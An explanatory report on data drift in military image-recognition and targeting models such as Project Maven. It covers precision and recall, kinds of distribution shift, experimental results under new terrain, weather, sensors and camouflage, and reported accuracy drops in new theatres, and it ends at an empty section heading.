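# Data drift in fielded military image-recognition and targeting models

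## How military image-recognition models work and what data drift is

Armed forces and intelligence agencies collect far more drone video and satellite imagery than their analysts can watch. Image-recognition models go through this material first and mark vehicles, people, ships and buildings for an analyst to check. Developers train these models on example images, and the models work best on images that resemble the examples. Data drift is a difference between the images a model receives in use and the images its developers used to train and test it. It can arise when conditions change, such as the season or the camera, or when somebody moves the model to another part of the world. Accuracy may then fall, even though the marks on the analyst's screen look much the same as before.

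### Project Maven

Most public information about the American military's use of such models concerns Project Maven. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, created the project on 26 April 2017 with a memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He first wanted software that could detect and classify objects in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State and raise alerts. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, an interview with the journalist who wrote a history of the project, describe five people watching a screen all day and still missing a lot. According to Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, the team had models running on drone footage from Somalia by the end of 2017 and at more than 60 sites in 2018. Around 2020, it began training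 models on satellite photographs, since satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

Project Maven makes detectors, the models that mark objects in imagery. It also led to the Maven Smart System, a software platform built mainly by Palantir that shows those detections on a map with many other data feeds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, distinguishes the two and reports that US Central Command's version of the platform had 179 data sources in 2024. A senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) said the platform had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command uses it. In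 October the Marine Corps opened it to all its units, including the reserves; Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) notes that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer. The Coast Guard's plans also include it, as Harper reported in November in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026). These figures for access and use don't measure how well the detectors perform.

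### How a detector is made and used

To train a detector, people first label images by drawing a box round every object of interest and choosing its class from a fixed list. Maven's list had 38 classes in 2017, chosen largely with Islamic State in mind. Colonel Drew Cukor, the project's first chief, gave that figure in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He also described a large group of analysts and engineers cleaning up the data, and an arrangement with a data-labelling company covering both unclassified and classified networks. The training set came to include at least 4 million labelled images of military objects such as warships, according to the online encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*.

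The model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in an image and outputs boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. During training, a program measures how far this output is from the labels, changes the numbers slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats the process over the whole training set many times. Developers hold back some of the labelled images and test the trained network on them. These images normally come from the same collection as the rest, so a good test result shows only that the network works on new images similar to those it was trained on. After training, the adjustable numbers usually stay fixed until somebody retrains the model.

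For every new frame, the detector produces a list of candidate boxes, many with very low confidence scores. Software discards the candidates that score below a chosen threshold and passes on the rest. The Maven Smart System shows each remaining detection in a yellow box on the user's screen, and CSIS explains that a person remains responsible for validating the label. The same user can then compare the available aircraft and weapons and order a strike without leaving the platform.

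A confidence score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if the score is well calibrated, and many scores are not. *Deep Learning Techniques for Visual Counting* (2022) defines the score as the probability that a box contains an object, which is true only of a well-calibrated score. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of ways to catch such models' errors, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn that neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, so the raw scores are not a reliable way to detect errors.

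### Precision, recall and the word "accuracy"

Judging a detector requires ground truth, meaning correct labels established independently of the model. Labellers supply these for a test set. In the field, establishing them may require a second analyst, another sensor or a report from the ground, and for much of the imagery nobody ever does.

According to *A novel method for object detection using deep learning and CAD models* (2021), a detection is correct if its score exceeds the threshold, its class matches the ground truth and its box overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A common minimum is 0.5, the value used in *An Optimized YOLOv5 Based Approach For Real-time Vehicle Detection At Road Intersections* (2025). Detections that fail any of these conditions are false positives, and real objects with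 no matching detection are misses.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the objects really present that the detector finds. Suppose that a batch of drone imagery contains 100 vehicles and that testers run one detector over it at two thresholds:

| Confidence threshold | Correct detections | False detections | Missed vehicles | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
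| 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 40 | 60/75 = 80% | 60/100 = 60% |
| 0.3 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 90/150 = 60% | 90/100 = 90% |

Both rows show the same model. Lowering the threshold let it detect 30 more real vehicles but also added 45 false detections. An analyst searching for a hidden missile launcher might be glad to accept that trade-off, but an officer drawing up a list of targets probably should not.

For a model that gives each image a single label, accuracy is the share of labels that are right. Detectors have no equivalent measure, because it would have to count all the places where the detector correctly marked nothing, and an image contains no definite number of those. *Deep learning for brake squeal* (2020), an engineering paper that uses object detection to find brake noise, makes this point about missing "true negatives". Researchers mostly report mean average precision instead. For each class, they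 rank the detections by score and average the precision over all levels of recall, then they average the results over the classes. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) describes this as the most widely used metric. It is convenient, but averaging over the classes can hide one on which the detector fails badly.

Reports of a model's performance therefore need to name the metric. Ferreira and colleagues list the leading results of their time on two public benchmarks. On one, close to 91% of photographs were classified correctly, and on the other, the mean average precision for detection was around 63%. Because the metrics differ, the gap between these figures doesn't show which model was better. Claims about Maven have the same problem. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which has produced Maven's computer-vision models, credits the programme on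 its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* with improving model accuracy to match or exceed human performance at detection, classification and tracking. The three tasks have different measures, and an outsider would need the metric, the threshold and the imagery to check any of these claims. Kraus relates that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, but this figure concerns precision, and recall could have been high or low.

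Critics of the programme often use "accurate" in a different sense. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence Maven made targeting more accurate, and judges accuracy by harm to people. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars into an attack during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle and a ground commander called in an attack, which killed two people and severed the arm of a third, a farm labourer. The US military rejected the labourer's claim of harm. On this account, Maven identified the vehicle correctly, so a tester filling in the table above would have recorded a correct detection despite the casualties.

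### Data drift and its kinds

A stricter definition of data drift takes a little probability. Let X stand for an image, or a patch of one, and Y for its correct label. The training data have a joint distribution, P(X, Y), which records how often each kind of picture occurs together with each label. Data drift means that the joint distribution in the field is a different one:

$$P_{\text{field}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{train}}(X,Y)$$

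*Shift Happens* (2021) gives this definition under the name "dataset shift". The joint distribution can be split into factors in two equivalent ways, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lays out, and the kinds of drift correspond to changes in different factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X,Y) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, while the right label for any given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a truck covered in snow looks different but should still be labeled a truck. Ferreira and colleagues divide the sources of this shift into sensor faults, such as noise or shifted pixels, and changes outside the sensor, such as fog or nightfall. They use a separate category, "semantic shift", for known objects with unfamiliar features, such as a truck on its side or people in winter clothes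 when the detector was trained in summer. They separate it because cleaning up the image or switching to a backup camera doesn't help with an overturned truck. This report counts semantic shift as a kind of covariate shift.

Prevalence shift, also called label shift or prior probability shift, is a change in how common each class is, P(Y), without a change in what each class looks like, P(X | Y). It can severely reduce precision. Suppose the detector in the table, at the 0.7 threshold, is used over a quieter district with the same sort of background but 10 vehicles instead of 100. The detector handles each patch of ground as it did before, so it still finds 60% of the vehicles, which is now 6, and still produces about 15 false detections. Precision falls from 80% to 6/21, or 29%.

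The third possibility is concept shift, a change in what a label means, so that P(Y | X) itself changes. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspaper articles, which count as "local" or "world" news depending on where the newspaper is. A class like "truck" is fairly safe from concept shift, but "military vehicle" is less so because an army may start carrying troops in civilian pickups. The meaning of "hostile vehicle" can also change at a border. Better image quality would not help, because the same image now needs a different label.

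Some objects belong to none of a model's classes. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a driving model that has no class for dogs. The model cannot identify the dog correctly, whatever its confidence score. Similarly, a detector with 38 classes will either ignore an object outside those classes or mislabel it as one of them.

Real deployments mix these kinds of drift, and telling them apart may take more than imagery. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a paper on estimating how common each class is in a new dataset, notes that under its assumptions the data alone cannot distinguish prevalence shift from covariate shift. An analyst whose screen suddenly fills with vehicle detections faces a version of this problem. There may be more vehicles, or something about the new terrain may be causing false detections, and the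 analyst needs some ground truth to find out which.

Drift also differs from a loss of accuracy. Ferreira and colleagues point out that data can be safe even when they differ from the training set, and dangerous even when they resemble it. A detector may still work well on imagery that differs from its training set in ways that don't affect its performance. Drift is a good reason to measure accuracy again, because only measurement can show how much accuracy, if any, has been lost.

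### Decay over time and moves to a new place

A detector can work well in one place and then get worse as conditions there change, or it can be deployed somewhere it never suited. In Bateman and Manson's interview, Manson uses "algorithmic drift" for the gradual case, a tendency of algorithms to lose accuracy with use over time. The phrase can mislead, because use does not itself degrade a model. Unless somebody retrains it, the detector stays the same, and any decline comes from changes in the scene or the camera.

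The same interview gives a clear example of the other case, in which models are moved to a new setting. When US forces set up a targeting cell to support Ukraine in early 2022, the models had not decayed, but they had not been adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The training and field distributions differ in both cases, and "data drift" here means either. Gradual decay is easier to notice, because anyone who kept a record of the detector's earlier good performance in the same place can see the decline. A newly moved detector has no local record, so it may perform as poorly in its first week as in its tenth, with no drop to notice. A review of gradual decay should therefore ask who was monitoring the detector, and a review of a move should ask who decided that the old test results applied to the new place.

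### Outdated reference data

Military targeting also depends on stored lists of sites, which record what each one is and whether it is off limits. These lists go out of date too, and the resulting errors can look like failures of image recognition. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026). The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The building had once belonged to an adjacent military base, and the database still listed it as part of that base. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes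 how, sometime between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and a sports field appeared on the asphalt.

In these accounts, the error was an old record that people failed to check, which did not require a detector to misread an image. Such a record stays wrong until somebody corrects it, however good the detectors are. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was probably a fixed site on a list that Central Command had kept for decades.

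Later reporting complicates that article's headline but does not make the case one of data drift. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), citing CNN, reports that users of the target-development platform ignored alerts to re-verify old intelligence because they wanted to move quickly. By September, officials familiar with an unreleased Pentagon review were also blaming overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated entries, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of the American coverage. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. Retraining a detector would not have fixed this misplaced trust in the platform. Image recognition might still have helped. Albergotti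 writes that reviewers who notice an anomaly can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite pictures of a site, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab.

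## Why new terrain, weather, sensors and targets lower accuracy

A detector can fail on a perfectly current image. In covariate shift, the right label for each image stays the same, so it may seem odd that a model which has learned the labels well should do worse. Piratla (2022), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, gives the usual explanation. Some features of an image go with the object everywhere, such as the outline of a truck. Others only happened to go with it in the training set, such as a dirt road underneath. Training makes the network use both, because both help it to reproduce the labels. If X<sub>c</sub> stands for the stable features and X<sub>s</sub> for the incidental ones, then in a new place

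$$P_{\text{field}}(Y \mid X_c) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X_c), \qquad P_{\text{field}}(Y \mid X_s) \neq P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X_s)$$

and a model that leans on X<sub>s</sub> goes wrong. Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this, because the held-back images contain the same coincidences. Piratla illustrates the point with a story about a model that seemed to recognise tanks in forests but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The thesis cites only a blog post for the story, so it is an illustration and not evidence.

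Accuracy also falls when the training set lacks examples of the new conditions. If it has no snow scenes, the network is never tested on snow during training, and its output on such scenes is close to guesswork.

Data drift lowers accuracy by changing the scores a model assigns. A real vehicle may score below the threshold and not appear on the analyst's screen, a rock may score above it and appear there, or a tank may score highest under the wrong class.

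### Background and vegetation

New terrain can change everything around a vehicle while the vehicle itself looks almost the same. A sand-coloured truck that stood out on asphalt blends into a desert track, and the detector misses it. Sheds, boulders and hard-edged shadows about the size of a vehicle can cause false detections. Tree canopy hides part of a vehicle's outline. The Maven models' reported trouble in snow and jungle, described in the next section, fits this pattern.

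Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested the effect of background directly in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*. They produced 5,453 artificial overhead images covering nine types of scene and ran nine detectors on them, made by training three designs separately on each of three collections of real aerial imagery. Average precision on urban scenes was more than a point below the overall figure for all nine detectors. The same was true of industrial scenes for seven detectors and desert scenes for only two, which suggests that these detectors found clutter harder than bare ground.

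The team then added about 2,000 real images of each scene type that the detectors handled poorly to training sets of 28,000 to 147,000 images. Average precision rose by up to 13 points, although the test images were still artificial. When the team added the same number of random images from other collections, two of the three detector designs got worse on most scene types. This suggests that the detectors needed images with the right backgrounds, not just more images.

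A test on landmines shows what a change of country can do. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, trained 35 detector configurations on pictures of two types of surface mine, taken in Italy from a ground robot. The mines were harmless stand-ins. The team tested every detector on further Italian pictures and then on 4,436 pictures from the United States, keeping the confidence threshold that had worked best in Italy. Six of the results follow, in per cent, with mean average precision (mAP) measured at an overlap of 0.5:

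| Detector | mAP, Italy | mAP, US | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 90.8 | 47.0 | 84.7 | 39.7 | 91.8 | 45.9 |
| YOLOv12-XLarge | 89.3 | 42.3 | 82.5 | 36.1 | 91.0 | 39.0 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.5 | 67.5 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 85.1 | 72.3 | 75.0 | 59.9 | 92.5 | 78.5 |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 78.8 | 18.7 | 70.2 | 18.4 | 92.8 | 54.0 |
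| D-FINE-XLarge | 77.9 | 44.9 | 76.4 | 36.1 | 91.1 | 97.8 |

All 35 models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. YOLOv12-Small fell from first in Italy to fifteenth in the United States, while RF-DETR-Large rose from eighteenth to first. A buyer who had seen only the Italian results would have had no reason to choose RF-DETR-Large, especially since it was also the slowest model.

For many of the detectors, recall fell further than precision. In the most extreme case, D-FINE-XLarge missed almost two-thirds of the American mines, but a higher share of its detections were correct than in Italy, so someone checking only its detections would have thought it had improved.

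The test doesn't show how much of the loss came from terrain. Vegetation, slope, camera position and the size and colour of the mines changed at the same time, and Lekhak and colleagues say they could not separate these effects. They also found that some of the loss in the dataset's original version came from a labelling error rather than drift, because the American labels had the two mine classes swapped. When the team corrected the swap and rescored the same detections, the average result for five detectors rose from 10% to 35%.

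### Snow, haze and rain

Haze scatters some of the light from the ground before it reaches the camera and adds a pale glow of its own. A standard approximation is

$$I = tJ + (1-t)A$$

where J is the brightness of a point on the ground, A the brightness of the haze, t the share of light that gets through and I what the camera records. The difference between any two points shrinks by the factor t. If a truck differs from the road by 40 grey levels on a clear day, it differs by 20 when half the light gets through. Edges weaken with it, and a detector relies heavily on edges. Falling snow and rain put streaks and specks over the object, while lying snow covers roofs and bonnets and turns a dark background white.

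Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, measured the effect of weather in a simulator, where they could hold the rest of the scene constant. Their dataset, MDS-A, consists of views from a drone looking straight down on a simulated city. They made six training sets of 1,000 images, one clear and five dominated by dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow, and trained one detector of the same design on each. They tested every detector on 100 new images of its own weather, then on three sets of 1,000 images in which several kinds of bad weather could be strong at once. The table gives precision and recall in per cent:

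| Training weather | Own weather | Mixed set 1 | Mixed set 2 | Mixed set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 75 / 62 | 35 / 27 | 16 / 14 | 50 / 35 |
| Dust | 75 / 65 | 59 / 54 | 43 / 25 | 58 / 47 |
| Fog | 73 / 62 | 56 / 53 | 40 / 25 | 55 / 42 |
| Maple leaves | 76 / 70 | 60 / 55 | 45 / 25 | 61 / 53 |
| Rain | 75 / 65 | 60 / 54 | 46 / 25 | 57 / 47 |
| Snow | 75 / 69 | 59 / 55 | 44 / 26 | 63 / 52 |

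The six detectors performed almost equally well in the weather they were trained on. In mixed weather, the one trained on clear images performed by far the worst, and on the second set it found only one object in seven. Training on any one kind of bad weather improved performance in the others, perhaps because each of the five bad-weather training sets also contained weak versions of the other effects. The clear-weather detector was the only one trained without any of these effects.

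Ngu and colleagues also tried to filter out the errors. A program learned rules for correct detections from the training data, such as that pedestrians and vehicles should not overlap, and discarded detections that broke them. On the second mixed set, this raised the clear-weather detector's precision from 16% to 54% and lowered its recall by one point. The snow and dust detectors gained two or three points of precision, and the other three did not change. Such rules can remove false detections but cannot add objects the detector missed, so the clear-weather detector's recall remained low, at 13%.

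### Light, season and the comparison of causes

When the sun is low, shadows lengthen and can merge with dark vehicles or be mistaken for them. Exposure also changes, which makes the whole image lighter or darker. Between summer and winter, trees lose the leaves that hid a vehicle, fields change colour, and snow or mud covers the roads. A detector trained in one season has learned how vehicles contrast with that season's ground, so it may be less accurate in another season even though the vehicles are the same.

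Li, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *REOBench*, put many such changes on a common scale. They took a public set of aerial and satellite photographs, distorted it digitally in twelve ways at five strengths, and tested eight detectors built on models pretrained for this kind of imagery. The detectors lost between 5.5 and 8.5 points of mean average precision on average. For one of them, the larger version of RemoteCLIP, the score on clean images was 70.2% and the losses were as follows:

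| Distortion | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Change of scale | 12.8 |
| Black and white specks, as from transmission errors | 11.0 |
| Motion blur | 7.5 |
| Rotation | 6.7 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 6.6 |
| Random sensor noise | 6.5 |
| Compression | 6.4 |
| Missing strips of data | 4.8 |
| Brightness and contrast | 3.7 |
| Cloud | 3.6 |
| Haze | 3.4 |
| Sideways shift | 1.6 |

In Li and colleagues' test, change of scale lowered accuracy more than any other distortion for seven of the eight detectors. Haze and cloud lowered it surprisingly little, far less than weather did in MDS-A. The two tests used different images, models and strengths of effect, and MDS-A combined several effects, while Li and colleagues applied them one at a time.

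Several image faults together can lower accuracy much more than any one of them alone. In *RSPDBench*, Bin Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in satellite images, basing their strength on the published specifications of two real satellite systems. When they combined wrong brightness, lower resolution and noise, or several mismatches between colour bands, performance fell by up to 38 percentage points more than it did with the worst single fault. Their models classified whole images or mapped land cover rather than detecting objects, but the finding probably applies to object detection too. For example, when a drone flies higher than usual on a hazy evening, objects in its images are smaller and paler, and the images are noisier.

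### Viewing angle and resolution

A truck's wheels, windows and cab are visible from the side, but from directly above it looks like a rectangle. A model trained on one view therefore has few familiar features to use in the other. Intermediate angles can also affect accuracy. Piratla cites an experiment in which a detector's average precision for the same sofa ranged from 0.1 to 1 as the camera moved around it.

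Resolution determines how many pixels cover an object. At 12.5 centimetres per pixel, the resolution Panev and colleagues used, a car five metres long and two metres wide covers 40 by 16 pixels. At 50 centimetres per pixel it covers 10 by 4, and at one metre about 5 by 2. As resolution falls, the gap between a truck's cab and cargo bed disappears first, then the difference between a truck and a bus, and finally the difference between a vehicle and a shed. A detector may therefore start misclassifying objects before it starts missing them.

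Retraining helps less with coarser resolution than with other faults, because it cannot recover features smaller than a pixel. Bin Faruk and colleagues imitated a coarser camera by blurring each image, averaging blocks of pixels and enlarging the result to its original size. On one dataset, they then retrained the final layer of each model on degraded images. That removed about 75% of the loss from noise and from mismatched colour bands, but coarser resolution still lowered the score by about 20% relative to clean images. Retraining the whole network might recover some more of that loss.

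### Different sensors and compressed video

Two cameras pointed at the same truck produce different pixel values because they differ in colour response, sharpness and noise, and their software sharpens and brightens images differently. People adjust to these differences without noticing, but a network may have learned the fine texture of one camera's images as part of what a truck looks like.

Moving from visible light to infrared is a larger change. A thermal infrared camera shows a running engine as a bright patch, but a parked truck may fade into the ground when both are the same temperature. Infrared works at night but is still subject to drift. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial shifts within and between sets of infrared drone imagery, caused by differences in time of day, altitude, weather and sensors.

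Drones also have to compress their video to send it over a radio link. Compression discards fine detail, often in square blocks, so small objects lose their texture and gain false edges. The compressed feed a unit uses therefore differs from the original recordings a developer trains on, even when both come from the same camera over the same town. In the REOBench test, compression lowered the detector's score by 6.4 points, nearly twice as much as haze did.

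### Covered, damaged and unfamiliar targets

An adversary has reason to make targets look different. Netting breaks up a vehicle's outline, branches make its surface look like the background, and a tarpaulin hides the features that distinguish one class from another. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, tested a detector trained on 15 classes of uncamouflaged military vehicle. The test set was 303 photographs of camouflaged vehicles from seven of those classes, mostly close-ups taken from the ground in which the vehicle was still easy to see. The difficulty was identifying its class, because six of the seven classes have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks.

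The team used image generators to add camouflage to the training pictures and test whether missing examples had lowered accuracy. Mean average precision rose by 20.1 points on vehicles under foliage and by 14.4 on vehicles under netting. Plain black bars over parts of the vehicles helped less, so the detector had benefited from the realistic leaves and nets as well as from training on partly hidden vehicles. The gain was only 4.4 points for multi-spectral camouflage, which is designed to work against several kinds of sensor, even after the team had tuned a generator on real examples. Detection from overhead would probably be harder still, because a net can hide the whole vehicle.

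Damage and modification change the object itself. A burnt-out tank may have lost its turret, and a working one may carry an anti-drone cage that hides the turret from above. The detector can miss or mislabel either one. An analyst counting an enemy's remaining tanks does not want wrecks marked as tanks, so the developer has to decide how to treat them when choosing the labels. For an entirely new type of vehicle, the best a model can do is assign a broad class such as "armoured vehicle", if it has one.

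### Radar imagery

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from microwave pulses that an aircraft or satellite sends out as it moves. It works at night and through cloud, so darkness and haze, two of the causes of lower accuracy above, hardly affect it. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes other causes that are specific to SAR.

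The brightness of a radar pixel depends on how the echoes from everything inside it add up:

$$\text{brightness} = \left|\sum_k a_k\, e^{-i4\pi r_k/\lambda}\right|^2$$

Here a<sub>k</sub> is the strength of the echo from reflector k, r<sub>k</sub> its distance from the radar and λ the wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, typical of many military radars, moving one of two equal reflectors less than a centimetre further away is enough to make their echoes cancel instead of reinforcing each other. This interference produces speckle, the grain that covers every radar image, and makes a vehicle's appearance very sensitive to its position. Metal plates that meet at a corner look bright from one direction and vanish from another, so a small turn of the vehicle, a rotated turret or a slightly steeper view can rearrange the bright points a model uses to recognise it.

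Tall objects also make vehicles harder to detect by radar. The top of a building is nearer to the radar than its base, so it appears shifted towards the radar and can overlap a vehicle parked in front. No echo returns from the shadow behind the building. In a town or forest, a vehicle's echo may be little stronger than those around it. The detector then misses the vehicle or mistakes a bright piece of wall for one.

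Zhou and colleagues report that models trained under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor changes. This drop often doesn't show up in results on the best-known test set, MSTAR, an American collection from the 1990s with 14,557 radar images of ten types of vehicle. Recent models score so well on MSTAR that it can hardly be used to tell them apart. Labelled radar images are also scarce, so developers often start from a network trained on ordinary photographs, whose features suit reflected light better than microwave echoes. Good results from a detector on optical images are therefore weak evidence that its radar counterpart will work well.

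### Do larger and general-purpose models lose less?

Many developers now start from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on a huge and varied collection of images, and adapt it to their task. Because its training images cover more kinds of scene, such a model may lose less accuracy from drift. The tests partly support this, but they do not show that size alone is enough.

The best evidence that larger models hold up better comes from the landmine test. RF-DETR-Large, which lost only eight points, is built on DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. A smaller version built on a smaller DINOv2 fell from 84.8% to 60.0%, so size did help within this family. Yet Faster R-CNN, a much older design with about a third as many parameters as RF-DETR-Large, beat that smaller version in the United States. In the YOLOv12 family, the largest model did worse in the United States than a model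 less than a sixth of its size.

Li and colleagues compared two sizes of the same models on distorted aerial images and concluded that larger ones may be more sensitive to distortion in detection. The larger RemoteCLIP lost 6.2 points and the smaller lost 5.5. But the larger one had started nearly ten points higher, and both lost about 9% of their score on undistorted images. The larger one still scored much higher on the distorted images (64.0% against 54.9%), which is what a user would care about.

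Pretraining also affects how much accuracy a model loses. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) introduced a method that pretrains a model on instructions and answers about images from its own field. The resulting detector averaged 69.0% under the REOBench distortions, a loss of 4.4 points, which was smaller than the loss of any earlier model it was compared with. Training specifically for robustness accounted for only a small part of that advantage.

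Results are much worse when nobody adapts the model. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors that search for whatever objects a user names and were trained mainly on ground-level photographs. On 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 80 classes of object, the best detector, OWLv2, found 25% of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false. Tsourveloudis attributes the poor results mostly to confusion among the 80 class names, because another model, Grounding DINO, did about 15 times better when it received only the names of the classes present in each image. Even then, it found less than 4% of the objects. The unfamiliar view from above must explain much of the remaining error.

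An untuned model can do well on easier material. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose model on 289 pictures of vehicles that they had already cropped from three videos of the war in Ukraine. The model named the right type of vehicle in 81% and 88% of the pictures from two videos, but in only 45% from the third. They attributed this difference, which an average over the three videos would have hidden, to video quality.

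No single model is the most robust to every kind of change. In tests by Bin Faruk and colleagues, the ranking of models under lower resolution was largely reversed when brightness changed instead. All these systems are also small compared with the strongest general-purpose models of late 2026. The largest detector that Tsourveloudis tested has 435 million parameters. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to test them on the imagery in question.

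### When targets become rarer

As the earlier example of a quieter district showed, precision can fall simply because there are fewer vehicles. It falls further when difficult terrain makes the detector less accurate as well. Suppose that an area is divided into 10,000 image tiles, none with more than one vehicle, and that the false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles in which the detector marks something. If π is the share of tiles with a vehicle, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

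$$\frac{\text{correct detections}}{\text{false detections}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The first factor depends only on the area and the second only on the detector. Prevalence shift changes the first, and the causes described earlier in this section change the second. The table shows each change alone and then both together:

| Vehicles | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct detections | False detections | Precision |
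|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% | 1% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 500 | 50% | 3% | 250 | 285 | 47% |
| 50 | 80% | 1% | 40 | about 100 | 29% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% | 25 | about 299 | 8% |

With 500 vehicles and a detector that suits the terrain, precision (the share of detections that are correct) is 80%. Difficult terrain alone reduces it to 47%, and a drop to 50 vehicles alone reduces it to 29%. When both happen, an analyst has to look at about 13 detections to find one vehicle, and the detector misses half the vehicles.

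Better training can raise recall (r) and lower the false-alarm rate (f), but it doesn't change how many vehicles are in the area. To get back to 81% precision with 50 vehicles and the original recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce recall.

Precision can also rise when more of the pictures contain targets, because a detector has fewer empty pictures in which to raise a false alarm. In the landmine test, 27% of the Italian test pictures contained a mine, against 81% of the American ones. This may partly explain why D-FINE-XLarge's precision rose on the American pictures while it missed most of the mines.

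## Reported accuracy losses in new theatres

Accounts of fielded military detectors are less detailed than the landmine and weather experiments. Kraus notes that Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years and has a classified budget. Nearly every public figure for its detectors' performance in a new theatre comes from one Bloomberg journalist, Katrina Manson, who wrote a magazine article about the Maven Smart System in February 2024 and a book about the whole project in 2026. Reviews and interviews have since repeated the book's figures, so the same number can appear in several places without independent confirmation.

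The book draws on hundreds of interviews, and Kraus raises the possibility that some interviewees gave a curated view of the project. A curated account would presumably make the project look better, and the failures described below do not. This makes the figures slightly more credible, but not precise.

*Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, a book excerpt (Manson, 2026), helps explain why these failures came to light in real operations. Colonel Cukor, the project's first chief, pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars. He argued that this was the only way to improve them and to teach a new generation of fighters to use and trust them. One drawback is that a model may be deployed to a new theatre without a careful test result from the old one, leaving little to compare its later performance with.

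### From Afghanistan to the Philippines

*The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that the success rate of Maven's detection models eventually reached 70% in Afghanistan but dropped to 30% in the Philippines. The models had also made mistakes in the places they were built for. Early models in Somalia labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018, before the software improved, it mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

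The review attributes the drop to the change in background, from people walking across dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan to people walking in front of thick green jungle in the Philippines. Manson gave a similar account in an interview with The Wire China, an online magazine, describing a drop to "30 percent accuracy or lower" against a largely green background. She said the objects were also different. If so, better jungle backgrounds in the training set would have solved only part of the problem.

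Neither account gives the date of the comparison, the number of images, the type of camera or the scorer's name. They also differ slightly on what the models were meant to detect. The review mentions people, while the interview mentions objects in general.

A drop of this size is still believable. In the landmine test, one detector's recall fell by 45 points between Italy and the United States, while another's fell by only 13. The Philippine figure therefore applies to the models Maven had at the time, and a different model might have performed much better in the same jungle.

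The true result in the jungle could also have been worse than reported. If labellers counted the people by looking at the same video, they could not mark anyone the tree canopy hid completely, and such a person would not count as a miss. Desert footage has the same problem to a much smaller extent.

### The first months in Ukraine

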